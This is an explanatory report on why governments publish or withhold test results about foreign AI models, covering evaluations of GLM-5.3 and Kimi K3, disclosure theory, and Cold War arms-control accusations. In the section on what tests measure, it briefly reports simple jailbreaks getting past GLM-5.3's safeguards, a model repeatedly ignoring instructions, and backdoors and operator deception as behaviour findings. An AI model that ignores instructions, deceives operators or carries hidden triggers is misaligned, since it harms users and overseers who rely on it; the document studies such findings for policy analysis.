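# Testing a foreign power's AI model: how political costs shape what governments publish

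## What it means for a state to test another country's AI model

On 17 September 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government agency, published an assessment of how well GLM-5.3, an AI model from the Beijing company Z.ai, can break into computer systems. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported later that month that CAISI had ranked the model as the most capable at hacking among models that anyone can download. Six days after the assessment came out, China's president landed near Washington for a state visit (Xinhua, *Xi lands in U.S. for state visit, greeted by Trump at airport*, 2026).

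Britain set up the first state institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023, and by the end of October 2026 American, British and Japanese institutes had all published results on Chinese models. A government that tests a foreign model has to decide whether to publish the results while its diplomats and exporters are dealing with the model's home country. An unfavourable finding is one that makes a model, its developer or its home country look unsafe or inferior. Publishing one can bring retaliation or harm a negotiation, but withholding it leaves the model's users unaware of what the tests found.

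### What the tests measure

Testers call a structured test of this sort an evaluation. Most evaluations measure what a model can do (capability), how well its protections against misuse hold (safeguards), or how it acts when nobody has asked it for anything harmful (behaviour).

Capability is the easiest to quantify. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps from the first foothold to the goal, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The testers gave the model ten attempts, with a fixed limit on the text it could read and write, and counted how many steps it completed. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and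 completed all 32 steps once. The network has no defenders, the test doesn't penalize actions that would set off an alarm, and the builders deliberately included a way in. The single success is therefore evidence of little more than an ability to attack small, badly defended networks once someone has given the model a way in.

CAISI combines the results from many such tasks into one score to compare models. Its method is inspired by item response theory, a statistical technique from exam marking that estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability at the same time. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about ten in eleven. Kimi K3's score had a wider margin of error than the others because it was based on a single set of 41 tasks.

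Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Testers make such requests, first plainly and then with tricks, and count how often the model complies. In May 2024, Britain's institute found in its first public results that relatively simple tricks of wording often worked, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic designed the test and competes with Z.ai, which is a reason for someone else to repeat it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks that the two governments set.

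Behaviour is harder to define. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests of GLM-5.3 by the security firm Irregular. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, which is a capability result. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a behaviour result. Deceiving an operator also counts as behaviour, as does a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model act against its user. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A finding of this third kind is the closest to an accusation, since a backdoor implies that somebody put it there.

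Whether a capability score is unfavourable depends on who reads it. On its download page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai advertises the model's gains in finding and exploiting software flaws, and adds that this ability "developed faster than we expected". A high score for hacking helps sell the model to security teams but alarms an interior ministry. The ministry would find a low score reassuring, even though that score would embarrass the company.

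### Open weights and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers its developer sets by training it. If the developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, alter it and remove its safety controls (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). A closed model runs only on machines its developer controls or approves, and outsiders send it questions and get answers.

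Whether a developer has released a model's weights largely determines whether a foreign government can test it. Within about six weeks of CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, Anthropic, Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute had each published tests of the same model. None of them needed Z.ai's consent, and Z.ai could have stopped them only by never releasing the weights.

An outsider can test a closed model by opening an account and typing in questions like any customer. This is enough for some tests of safeguards, but it is a poor way to measure capability, because when a model refuses to write an attack, the tester can't tell how good the attack would have been. In the Kimi K3 comparison, UK AISI and CAISI avoided this problem by testing the closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, which is never the case for the versions sold to the public. Only the developer can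 arrange such access, so the institutes sign agreements with developers. In the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, Google DeepMind promised Britain "priority technical access" to its most advanced models. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

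How fully a state can test a foreign model depends on its access to the model, which only roughly follows nationality. OpenAI has published an open-weight model, gpt-oss. Kimi K3 was still closed when the two institutes reported on it on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, and they ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. Still, the leading Chinese models have mostly been open and the leading American ones closed, and the House committee complained that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. This difference in access would tilt the public record towards findings about Chinese models even if no minister or diplomat interfered, so any estimate of political influence on the record needs to account for it first.

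### The institutes and their powers

The government bodies that do this work are usually called AI safety institutes, although several have dropped "safety" from their names. They are small technical offices inside larger ministries, and the two that matter most in this report began with no power to compel anyone.

Britain's AI Safety Institute came first. In the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers told Parliament that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not be responsible for decisions to release a model, and that it would not declare any system safe. It would share information with companies and other governments through voluntary channels. The institute is part of the department, whose secretary of state signs the access agreements with companies. It was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February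 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*. UK AISI is the common short form of both names.

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, since NIST has given the same title to its general topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026. The body published its assessment of GLM-5.3 and its earlier assessments of Chinese models under the name CAISI.

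NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate, which rests on voluntary agreements with developers and on unclassified evaluations. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the centre's 2025 change of name but told lawmakers that they still had to give it enough resources and authority. The mandate is blunter about foreign models than the British paper is. The centre is to assess "U.S. and adversary" systems and look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in the adversary systems. The same office is also to represent American interests abroad against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

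Japan's AI Safety Institute sits in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry. It published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Australia was still setting up an institute in May 2026, when the Australian Government (2026) announced an agreement with Britain to share information on AI capabilities and risks and how to test for them. The national bodies also meet in a network that does not include China. The US Commerce and State Departments launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

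### What a government can do with a finding

Once an institute has a test result, its government has several options and can choose more than one.

- It can publish the full report. CAISI did so for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3: 21 pages, with the benchmarks and the test set-up in appendices, so that another laboratory can check the work.
- It can publish a summary. CAISI (2026) put the key findings on GLM-5.2 on a web page beside the full text. A summary can also stand alone, and then nobody outside can tell what it leaves out.
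- It can publish results without naming the models. Readers learn how advanced models in general perform, and no company or country has to answer for it, but a buyer cannot act on the information.
- It can tell the developer privately. This works well for a closed model, which the company can repair in place. With open weights the chance closes on the day of release, because nobody can recall the copies. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, and a warning would have been most useful in those two weeks.
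- It can share the finding with allies. Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly and to share research and access to models, in the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*.
- It can classify the finding, or part of it. The House committee's November report on Chinese models has a public text and a classified annex. That is a legislature's report and not an institute's, but the method is open to any government with secrets to keep.
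- It can say nothing, about the result or about the test.

Britain has been fairly frank that it does not publish everything it finds. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* promised only "a select portion" of results, with limits on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information, and kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. These reasons are sensible but can be stretched, so a reader who sees no report on a given model cannot tell whether the institute found something dangerous, found something awkward, or never ran the test. Later publications occasionally reveal some of the unpublished work. The UK AI Security Institute had for some time been measuring how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking before it published a comparison. Its first public analysis put the gap at 4 to 7 months,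 compared with 6 to 10 months in internal evaluations of models released between January and September 2025.

Timing matters for every item on the list. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, counted three US assessments of Chinese models published by June 2026 and found that each appeared weeks or months after the analysts finished. If a newer model has replaced the tested one by then, the assessment still counts as published but is much less useful to anyone choosing a model.

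### Technical advice and official positions

Suppose a university laboratory and a government institute run the same 41 tasks on the same downloaded model and get the same score. Readers treat the university's score as advice and judge it by the method. The government's score comes from an office that answers to a minister, who can act on it by keeping the model out of public offices or restricting trade with its maker. CAISI already has an agreement to help evaluate the AI that federal agencies buy. NIST (2026) said in March that CAISI's aims include tracking the competition with China and shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI. A Chinese official who knows this will read a table of CAISI scores as a move in that competition, however careful the testers were.

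Ministers sometimes make the political meaning of a test explicit. In 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better on almost every measure. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", GovConExec reported. The benchmarks cannot establish that. Lutnick was stating a policy, and his statement made it hard to read the scores as anything but part of it.

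A private tester can make claims that would carry more political risk for a state. In June 2026, researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, meaning that Z.ai had trained it on their output without permission. The claim appeared in a news story, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If the Commerce Department had made the same claim, the US government would have been accusing Chinese industry of theft, and Beijing would almost certainly have responded.

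People also assume that a government knows more than it publishes. The founding paper of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) encouraged this assumption by arguing that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security, because these need "very sensitive knowledge". Readers may then suspect that a mild public verdict hides a harsh secret one, or take a clean result as an endorsement. UK AISI tries to prevent the second interpretation by insisting that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe.

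None of this makes the numbers wrong. CAISI and UK AISI both found GLM-5.2 as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, an American model from February 2026, though UK AISI rated it a little lower on longer attacks. The two institutes work closely together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected institutes would be, but two private firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had also found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models on security benchmarks. Anyone who doubts all four can download the model and test it. Outsiders can't do that with a closed model that its maker has opened to one government with the safeguards off, so they have to rely on what that government decides to tell them.

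## Why governments publish some findings and hold back others

A government that has tested a foreign model can gain from publishing in at least four ways. Users learn about a flaw and can switch to another model. Domestic companies win customers when a foreign product scores badly, and Howard Lutnick used CAISI's DeepSeek comparison for roughly this purpose. The minister in charge earns credit at home for vigilance. An institute that publishes inconvenient results as readily as convenient ones builds a reputation for candour, so people believe its next report.

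The drawbacks of publishing are harder to see from inside an institute because most of them affect other departments. The developer's home state may retaliate against exporters, or the developer may withdraw the access needed to test a closed model in depth. A badly timed finding can harm a negotiation unrelated to AI. Detailed results also reveal methods, which a developer can use to train its next model to pass the test and an attacker can use to get past the safeguards. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) notes that states have strategic reasons to conceal the evaluation standards they use in diplomatic, intelligence and security work. The same reasons apply when a test of a foreign model draws on secret knowledge. Finally, the institute may publish a mistake about a company that has a government's backing.

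How much each of these factors matters depends on the relationship between the two states. The table shows what the incentives alone suggest governments would do, which may differ from what they actually do.

| | Rival's model | Ally's model | Model from a power the tester depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain: protecting users | Depends on how many people at home use it | Depends on the same thing | High, but users have little to switch to |
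| Gain: winning markets | High | Low, and awkward between partners | Low without a home-made substitute |
| Gain: credit at home | Easy to earn | Small | Small, and critics may call it reckless |
| Gain: reputation for candour | Small, since readers expect criticism | High | Highest |
| Cost: retaliation | Probable, though fewer ties remain to cut | Improbable | Most damaging |
| Cost: lost access | None for open weights | High for closed models | Could end deep testing |
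| Cost: harm to talks | High before a summit | Moderate | High at any time |
| Cost: revealed methods | High if the developer trains to the test | Low, since the tester wants the developer to make repairs | Depends on how friendly the power is |
| Cost: public error | Supports a charge of bias | Embarrassing | Gives the stronger state a grievance |

The United States is both Britain's ally and home to the closed models that UK AISI can test properly only with their developers' help.

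Rochelle Terman, a political scientist who studies how governments criticise each other over human rights, told UChicago News that criticism from a strategic partner is more costly and more credible, while a target can easily reject a rival's accusation. Shaming rivals is common, she wrote in Public Seminar, but it often backfires by making the target defiant. A test report has an advantage over a human rights complaint because its main readers are buyers and users, who can act on it even if the developer rejects it.

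### The disclosure dilemma

The closest existing theory is in Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance*, a book about why states that have proof of another state's cheating so often keep it to themselves. Carnegie and Carson define a disclosure dilemma as a situation in which sharing sensitive information would advance a cooperative goal but would also let others adapt in ways that hurt the state that shared it. They call the political gain an "incrimination benefit" and the harm an "adaptation cost". If either is missing, there is no dilemma, and the state simply publishes or keeps quiet.

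During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States publicly released its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which exposed a broken Soviet pledge and rallied support for Washington. The next spring, the director of the CIA circulated a damage assessment concluding that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. Three decades later, the United States helped set up and fund the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but then refused to give it intelligence linking top leaders to the atrocities.

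Carnegie and Carson see two problems with publishing a conclusion without revealing how the government reached it. Without the details, a court or a peacekeeping mission lacks the information it needs to act. And a state that accuses someone usually has a stake in the outcome, so an audience that can't check the claim suspects manipulation.

When AI institutes keep their methods confidential, outsiders have more difficulty checking their findings. This is a small problem for open-weight models, because a sceptic can write similar tasks and run them. If the model is closed, the institute has to choose between revealing its methods and asking for trust.

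Carnegie and Carson assume that a state with evidence against itself or an ally faces no dilemma about disclosure. It doesn't want to incriminate either, so it withholds the evidence. With an ally, it can also apply pressure in private, which is often more effective. In the 1980s, the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union over a radar station while continuing to certify that its ally Pakistan had no nuclear bomb. The assumption fits AI less well, because the testing government's own citizens may be using an ally's flawed model, and staying silent would leave them exposed to the flaw.

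The book's remedy is an international body that works as a "bank vault". A state hands over its evidence in confidence, the body's experts check it against other sources, and the body publishes a conclusion without the sensitive details. This works only if the body can keep secrets and states believe its experts are competent and reasonably impartial. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that states shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, once it could protect what they gave it. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, warned that such sharing creates risks for the agencies on both sides, though he considered it critical to verifying arms control.

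Selective disclosure means that a state publishes some findings and holds back others according to whom they hurt or help. Secure storage for shared intelligence doesn't prevent this, because a state can still choose not to hand over evidence against a friend. In the book's example, outsiders can see that France has given a tribunal intelligence on one Serbian leader, but they can't see what France kept back about the others.

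The closest thing AI has to an international body that can hold governments' confidential findings is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expected national institutes to share results with partners at least confidentially, with the Network's meetings and the AI summits as two key venues. But China is not in the Network, so its judgment of a Chinese model would lack the appearance of impartiality that the theory requires, at least in Beijing.

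Friendship between states also doesn't fully explain why they stay silent. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson used declassified documents to work out what the United States did with its intelligence on 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes. It hid those of Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and, until 1990, Iraq. In their model, a state that enforces a rule hides a violation only if exposure won't make the violator stop and is likely to lead others to break the rule too. By 1969 Washington had concluded that Israel had a weapon and wouldn't give it up, and it feared that Arab states would then want one. Henry Kissinger wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

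South Korea and Taiwan also depended on American protection, but Washington did not hide their programmes because it expected that pressuring them would work. In the study, a programme counts as publicised even if American officials told only other governments, so the finding is only weak evidence of what newspaper readers learned.

Once a company has released an AI model's weights, publishing a finding can't reverse the release, and a report that the model is good at hacking helps attackers choose which one to download. These are close to the conditions under which this theory predicts that governments will hide a finding, and they hold most often for Chinese models. CAISI still published on GLM-5.3, though Z.ai's own advertising had probably left little to hide.

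### Why silence should expose bad news, and why it often doesn't

Economists have studied the same problem from the reader's side, asking what people should conclude when someone who might have news says nothing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a seller who may hide data about his product but may not lie about it. Suppose buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average. The seller with the best product loses from this assumption, so he shows his data. Buyers then know that silent sellers don't have the best product, which gives the seller with the second-best product a reason to show his data too. The same reasoning applies to each remaining seller until everyone has disclosed (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Silence is Safest*, 2018).

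Milgrom's shorter proof starts from the premise that a rational buyer's estimates are right on average. If silence made some sellers look better than they are, it would make others look worse, and those sellers would do better by disclosing. So in equilibrium no seller gains by hiding anything, and buyers assume the worst about any seller who stays silent. Economists call this result unravelling, and Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

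For a government that tests models, "bad news" is any result it would rather not announce, which means a flaw in an ally's model but may well mean a clean result for a rival's. If unravelling worked perfectly, readers would infer from silence that the ally's model had problems, or that testers had found little wrong with the rival's.

Milgrom said it works fully only if disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can detect that the seller is holding something back. He suggested treating the amount of data the seller holds as random and impossible to verify, but didn't develop the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, developed a theory of this kind for company managers. As Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017) explain in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, managers announce good news and stay silent about bad news. Investors can't assume the worst about every silent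 manager, because many have no news at all and investors can't tell which ones.

A sender can hide more by staying silent when the audience thinks it less likely that there is anything to hide. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) restates a version of Dye's result in which a manager publishes all news above a certain threshold, and the threshold falls as he becomes more likely to have news. Disclosure also depends on the audience being suspicious enough of silence, and in laboratory experiments people tend to trust it too much.

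Political costs can go into the same framework. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats every obstacle to publishing as a cost that the sender knows and the audience can only guess. The sender publishes when x − c ≥ P, where x is how good the news is for the sender, c is the cost of publishing it, and P is how good the audience will assume the news is if the sender stays silent. Dye's uninformed manager has an infinite cost in this framework. Because the cost varies, some bad news is published when the cost is low. The paper reports many negative surprises among companies' earnings forecasts, which models with one fixed cost would rule out. For a government, the cost changes with the diplomatic calendar, so a single harsh report on an ally's model is weak evidence against the theory, and a test should compare publication rates instead.

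What gets disclosed also depends on the discloser's interests. Hummel and colleagues find that managers who only want a high share price withhold extremely bad news and disclose moderately bad news, while managers whose interests are close to those of investors do the reverse. A government that cares about its own citizens is more like the second group, so it might publish a severe flaw in an ally's model and withhold a moderate one.

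### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are all invented. Half of all AI models have a serious flaw, and an institute tests 1,000 models from a rival and 1,000 from an ally. When it finds a serious flaw, it publishes the result for 90% of the rival's models and 30% of the ally's. When it finds no serious flaw, it publishes the result for 40% of the rival's models and 80% of the ally's.

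| Invented count | Rival's models | Ally's models |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, institute publishes | 450 | 150 |
| Flawed, institute stays silent | 50 | 350 |
| Clean, institute publishes | 200 | 400 |
| Clean, institute stays silent | 300 | 100 |

If readers know that the institute tested a model but no report appears, that is reassuring when the model is the rival's and alarming when it is the ally's. The rival's model is flawed in 50 of the 350 cases with no report, or about 14%, while the ally's is flawed in 350 of 450, or about 78%.

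An ally whose model had passed would soon press for publication, which would start a process called unravelling. As the share of clean results that were published rose from 80% towards 100%, the chance that a withheld result showed a flaw would rise towards certainty.

If the institute tests only half of the models and readers don't know which half, the rival's models with no published result include 275 flawed ones (250 untested and 25 tested) and 400 clean ones (250 untested and 150 tested). The chance that one of these models is flawed is therefore 275 out of 675, or about 41%. For the ally, it is 425 out of 725, or about 59%. Both figures have moved most of the way back to the 50% that readers started with. If the institute tested only one model in ten, the figures would be about 49% and 51%, and readers could infer almost nothing from the lack of a published result.

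An institute could undo much of this by listing every model it has tested, even if it published none of the results, but a government that wants to protect an ally has a good reason to prevent that.

In this example, readers who look only at published reports would wrongly conclude that the rival's models are worse than the ally's. The two sets of models are equally bad, but 69% of the reports on the rival's models describe a flaw, compared with 27% for the ally's.

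### Four predictions

The theory's main prediction is that governments publish unfavourable findings about rivals' models more often than about allies' models. A raw count can't test this because access to the models differs. A fairer comparison uses models that are equally easy to test, such as Chinese open-weight models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. It would count against the prediction if governments published unfavourable findings at equal rates for models of equal quality and access, or if an institute published findings of no flaws in rivals' models as readily as findings of flaws. The gap may also differ by type of finding. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021) found that states treat friends and adversaries more unequally on some issues than on others, depending on how sensitive the issue is for the accused state. Backdoors and deception are probably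 more sensitive than weak safeguards, so the gap should be largest for those findings.

Political costs should also lead testers to share findings about an ally's model with its developer before publishing them, because testers have influence with allied developers and need their goodwill. If an institute published findings on an allied model without warning the developer, that would be evidence against this explanation. Giving Chinese developers the same notice as American ones would also count against it, since that would suggest the institute was following the ordinary security practice of telling the maker first, whoever the maker is.

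The weakest prediction is that the timing of publication shifts around summits and negotiations. A government might hold a finding back to protect the talks or release it beforehand to gain leverage, and the theory doesn't predict which. CAISI published on GLM-5.3 six days before Xi Jinping arrived, which is evidence against the simpler version, in which governments stop publishing before a summit. Delays and clusters of reports can also have causes unrelated to diplomacy. In the model in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026), a sender with dated evidence releases good news at once and bad news only when it is old enough not to lower anyone's opinion of the present. A government could similarly wait to criticise an ally's model until the model's successor is out. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2010)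 shows that bad news from elsewhere can trigger a release, so a private firm's report might prompt an official one. If publication dates followed model releases and the end of testing regardless of the diplomatic calendar, that would count against the prediction.

A country that depends on both powers, such as one that runs on American AI and sells heavily to China, would probably rather publish through a joint report or an international body, or under a law that requires publication, so that neither power can say a minister chose to attack it. This prediction would fail if such a country published an unfavourable finding alone and with no legal duty to do so. It would also be much less convincing if the United States, which has the least need for this protection, used joint reports just as often, because countries might then be using them to save money and pool expertise.

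## Accusing treaty partners and allies of violations, 1981 to 2019

From 1981 to 2019 the United States repeatedly accused Moscow of breaking arms agreements, and from 1985 American presidents also had to certify each year that an ally, Pakistan, had no nuclear bomb. Declassified telegrams, memos and Soviet notes now let outsiders compare, at least in part, what officials told the public with what they knew. Outsiders can't do the same for an AI institute, because they can't read its internal papers to see what it knew when it published or stayed silent.

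### How a complaint travels

A complaint usually begins with what arms negotiators call national technical means, the satellites and listening posts a state uses to watch another from outside its territory. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that American satellites could see objects as small as four inches. But clouds and the long Arctic night could block their view, and a cruise missile with a range of 300 miles looked the same from orbit as one with a range of 3,000.

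The accusing state can then raise the matter in a confidential commission. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, created one, the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet delegates discussed suspected breaches and ambiguous cases. A government can back down more easily in private, because it hasn't yet denied anything publicly. In 1979 the Carter administration said that each time it had raised an activity in the commission, either the Soviets had stopped it or later information had settled the concern. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under Ronald Reagan, thought Carter had settled complaints by accepting violations.

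The third part of the system is a legal duty to report. A 1983 law required the president to report on whether the Soviet Union was complying with arms control agreements, and Congress later asked for both classified and unclassified versions. Thirty years later, the State Department was still publishing an annual compliance report that Congress required, as the Arms Control Association (2014) noted. Because the original law named only the Soviet Union, Congress had decided whose breaches the public would read about before any official could be selective.

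### Yellow rain

From the summer of 1975, refugees from Laos described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that sickened and killed villagers. Most of them were Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had armed against the communists. Similar reports followed from Cambodia and Afghanistan. According to *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001), the Carter administration protested through diplomatic channels to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union in 1979, and again to the Soviet Union in February 1980. All three governments rejected the charge. The administration then took its evidence to Congress, the United Nations and US allies, and in August 1980 published a 125-page collection of press accounts and declassified intelligence.

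Up to this point, the United States had followed the usual practice of telling the accused first. In July 1981, Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in American military intelligence, suggested that the symptoms matched poisoning by trichothecenes, toxins from moulds that grow on grain. A University of Minnesota laboratory reported finding three of these toxins in leaf and stem fragments from Cambodia. On 13 September, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons. If he was right, the Soviet Union had broken both the 1925 Geneva Protocol and the 1972 convention banning biological weapons.

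Laboratory tests undermined the physical evidence. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, looked at a sample under a microscope and saw mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples of the yellow material and found the same in every one. American officials disclosed the pollen in November 1982 and said the Soviets had added it to help the poison lodge in the lungs. Watson called the result "a very clever, clever mixture".

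Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, doubted this and began his own inquiry. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen in the spots came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. A weapon mixed in bulk at a factory would be unlikely to vary like that. The grains were also hollow, as pollen is after bees digest it. Meselson and a colleague described the spots by telephone to Thomas Seeley, a bee researcher at Yale, who said they were bee droppings.

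In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert went to Thailand and saw honeybees cover an acre or more with yellow spots that looked just like the refugees' samples. The bees were flying too high to be easily visible. Meselson and Robinson (2008) point out in *The Yellow Rain Affair* that Chinese scientists had published the same explanation in 1977, after villagers in Jiangsu province mistook a yellow shower for poison from aircraft.

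Later tests also failed to confirm the toxin results. The US Army's laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples, and Porton Down found none in about 70 environmental and medical ones. Both tested portions of the sample with the highest reading, and neither could confirm the Minnesota result. A 1987 internal American report listed positive results for 24 of 146 people used as controls. Defenders of the charge answered that the toxins had decayed before the later tests, and Tucker cites a Navy researcher who found that they disappear from a leaf's surface within a week. Meselson and Robinson reply that the pure toxins are stable and that no experiment shows them breaking down in samples stored as these were.

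The US government's handling of its own contrary evidence was worse than the original mistake. In November 1983, a joint State and Defense Department team began interviewing the refugees again. A man who had earlier described seeing a gas attack now said he had only heard about it from others. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the alleged attacks in Laos took place and had never seen one. In November 1985 the team cabled that its information was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The government never acknowledged this publicly, and Meselson and Robinson learned of it from telegrams declassified under the Freedom of Information Act. Reagan's compliance report of January 1984 had meanwhile stated the toxin charge as fact. The 1987 report repeated the charge (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson 1987, *Yellow Rain*), and the United States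 has never withdrawn it.

Allied governments weren't much more open. Tucker lists fourteen countries that investigated, most of which kept their findings to themselves. He attributes the silence to Reagan's confrontational stance towards Moscow and to fear that the dispute would wreck arms control. Australia expressed its doubts publicly. Britain endorsed the American charge in December 1982, eleven months after its own laboratory had found the pollen. It did not give Parliament Porton Down's negative toxin results until May 1986, some twenty months after the last of those tests. This is an unusually clear case of an ally withholding evidence from the public that would have embarrassed Washington, although Porton's scientists had told the Americans about the pollen privately.

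Haig spoke soon after the laboratory result arrived, so in a narrow sense the evidence set the date of his speech. But three scientists at an Army research centre concluded in 1994 that officials had released the allegation prematurely, for political effect and on weak evidence. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan official, offered the best defence when he told Tucker that intelligence never amounts to courtroom proof and that waiting for certainty would have risked thousands of lives. That argument would justify expressing concern more easily than announcing physical proof.

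Whether a chemical or biological weapon was used is not completely settled. Katz and Singer (2007), in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, reviewed declassified evidence and found strong support for the use of some such weapon, but not enough for a definite verdict. Bee droppings explain the yellow spots without ruling out the use of another agent, but this explanation makes it hard to trust witnesses who had handed in the spots as poison.

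The false charge about toxins may also have made a true one less credible. The January 1984 report accused the Soviet Union, in a single sentence, of both supplying toxins and maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme. Readers who knew that the supposed toxin deposits had been explained as bee droppings had reason to doubt both accusations, but defectors later confirmed that the weapons programme existed and was enormous.

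### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite detected a large radar that had been under construction for several years near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because one in the interior could help direct a nationwide missile defence. This one was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointed northeast across Soviet territory.

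Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, used a leaked secret report to describe the commission's talks. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the Siberian radar broke the ABM treaty, and asked him to halt construction. Starodubov called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track spacecraft. Ellis replied that from its location the radar could not follow Soviet crewed spacecraft as they launched, entered orbit or landed. The talks were confidential, but the radar was soon public knowledge. Hamm, in *Soviet SALT Cheating*, cites a newspaper column about it dated 27 July 1983.

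In his first compliance report, Reagan called the radar "almost certainly" a violation because of its siting, orientation and capability (Reagan Library, 1984). A year later, he called it a violation without the qualifier, on the same three grounds (Reagan Library, 1985). Classified evidence may have justified the change, but he mentioned none in the public message.

In private, Soviet officials agreed with him. In a December 1986 reference note, now in a National Security Archive collection, Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. He added that Soviet officials had given the Americans many explanations about space tracking. In August 1988 the Soviet official Viktor Karpov admitted over lunch that the radar was in the wrong place, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze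 publicly acknowledged to the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

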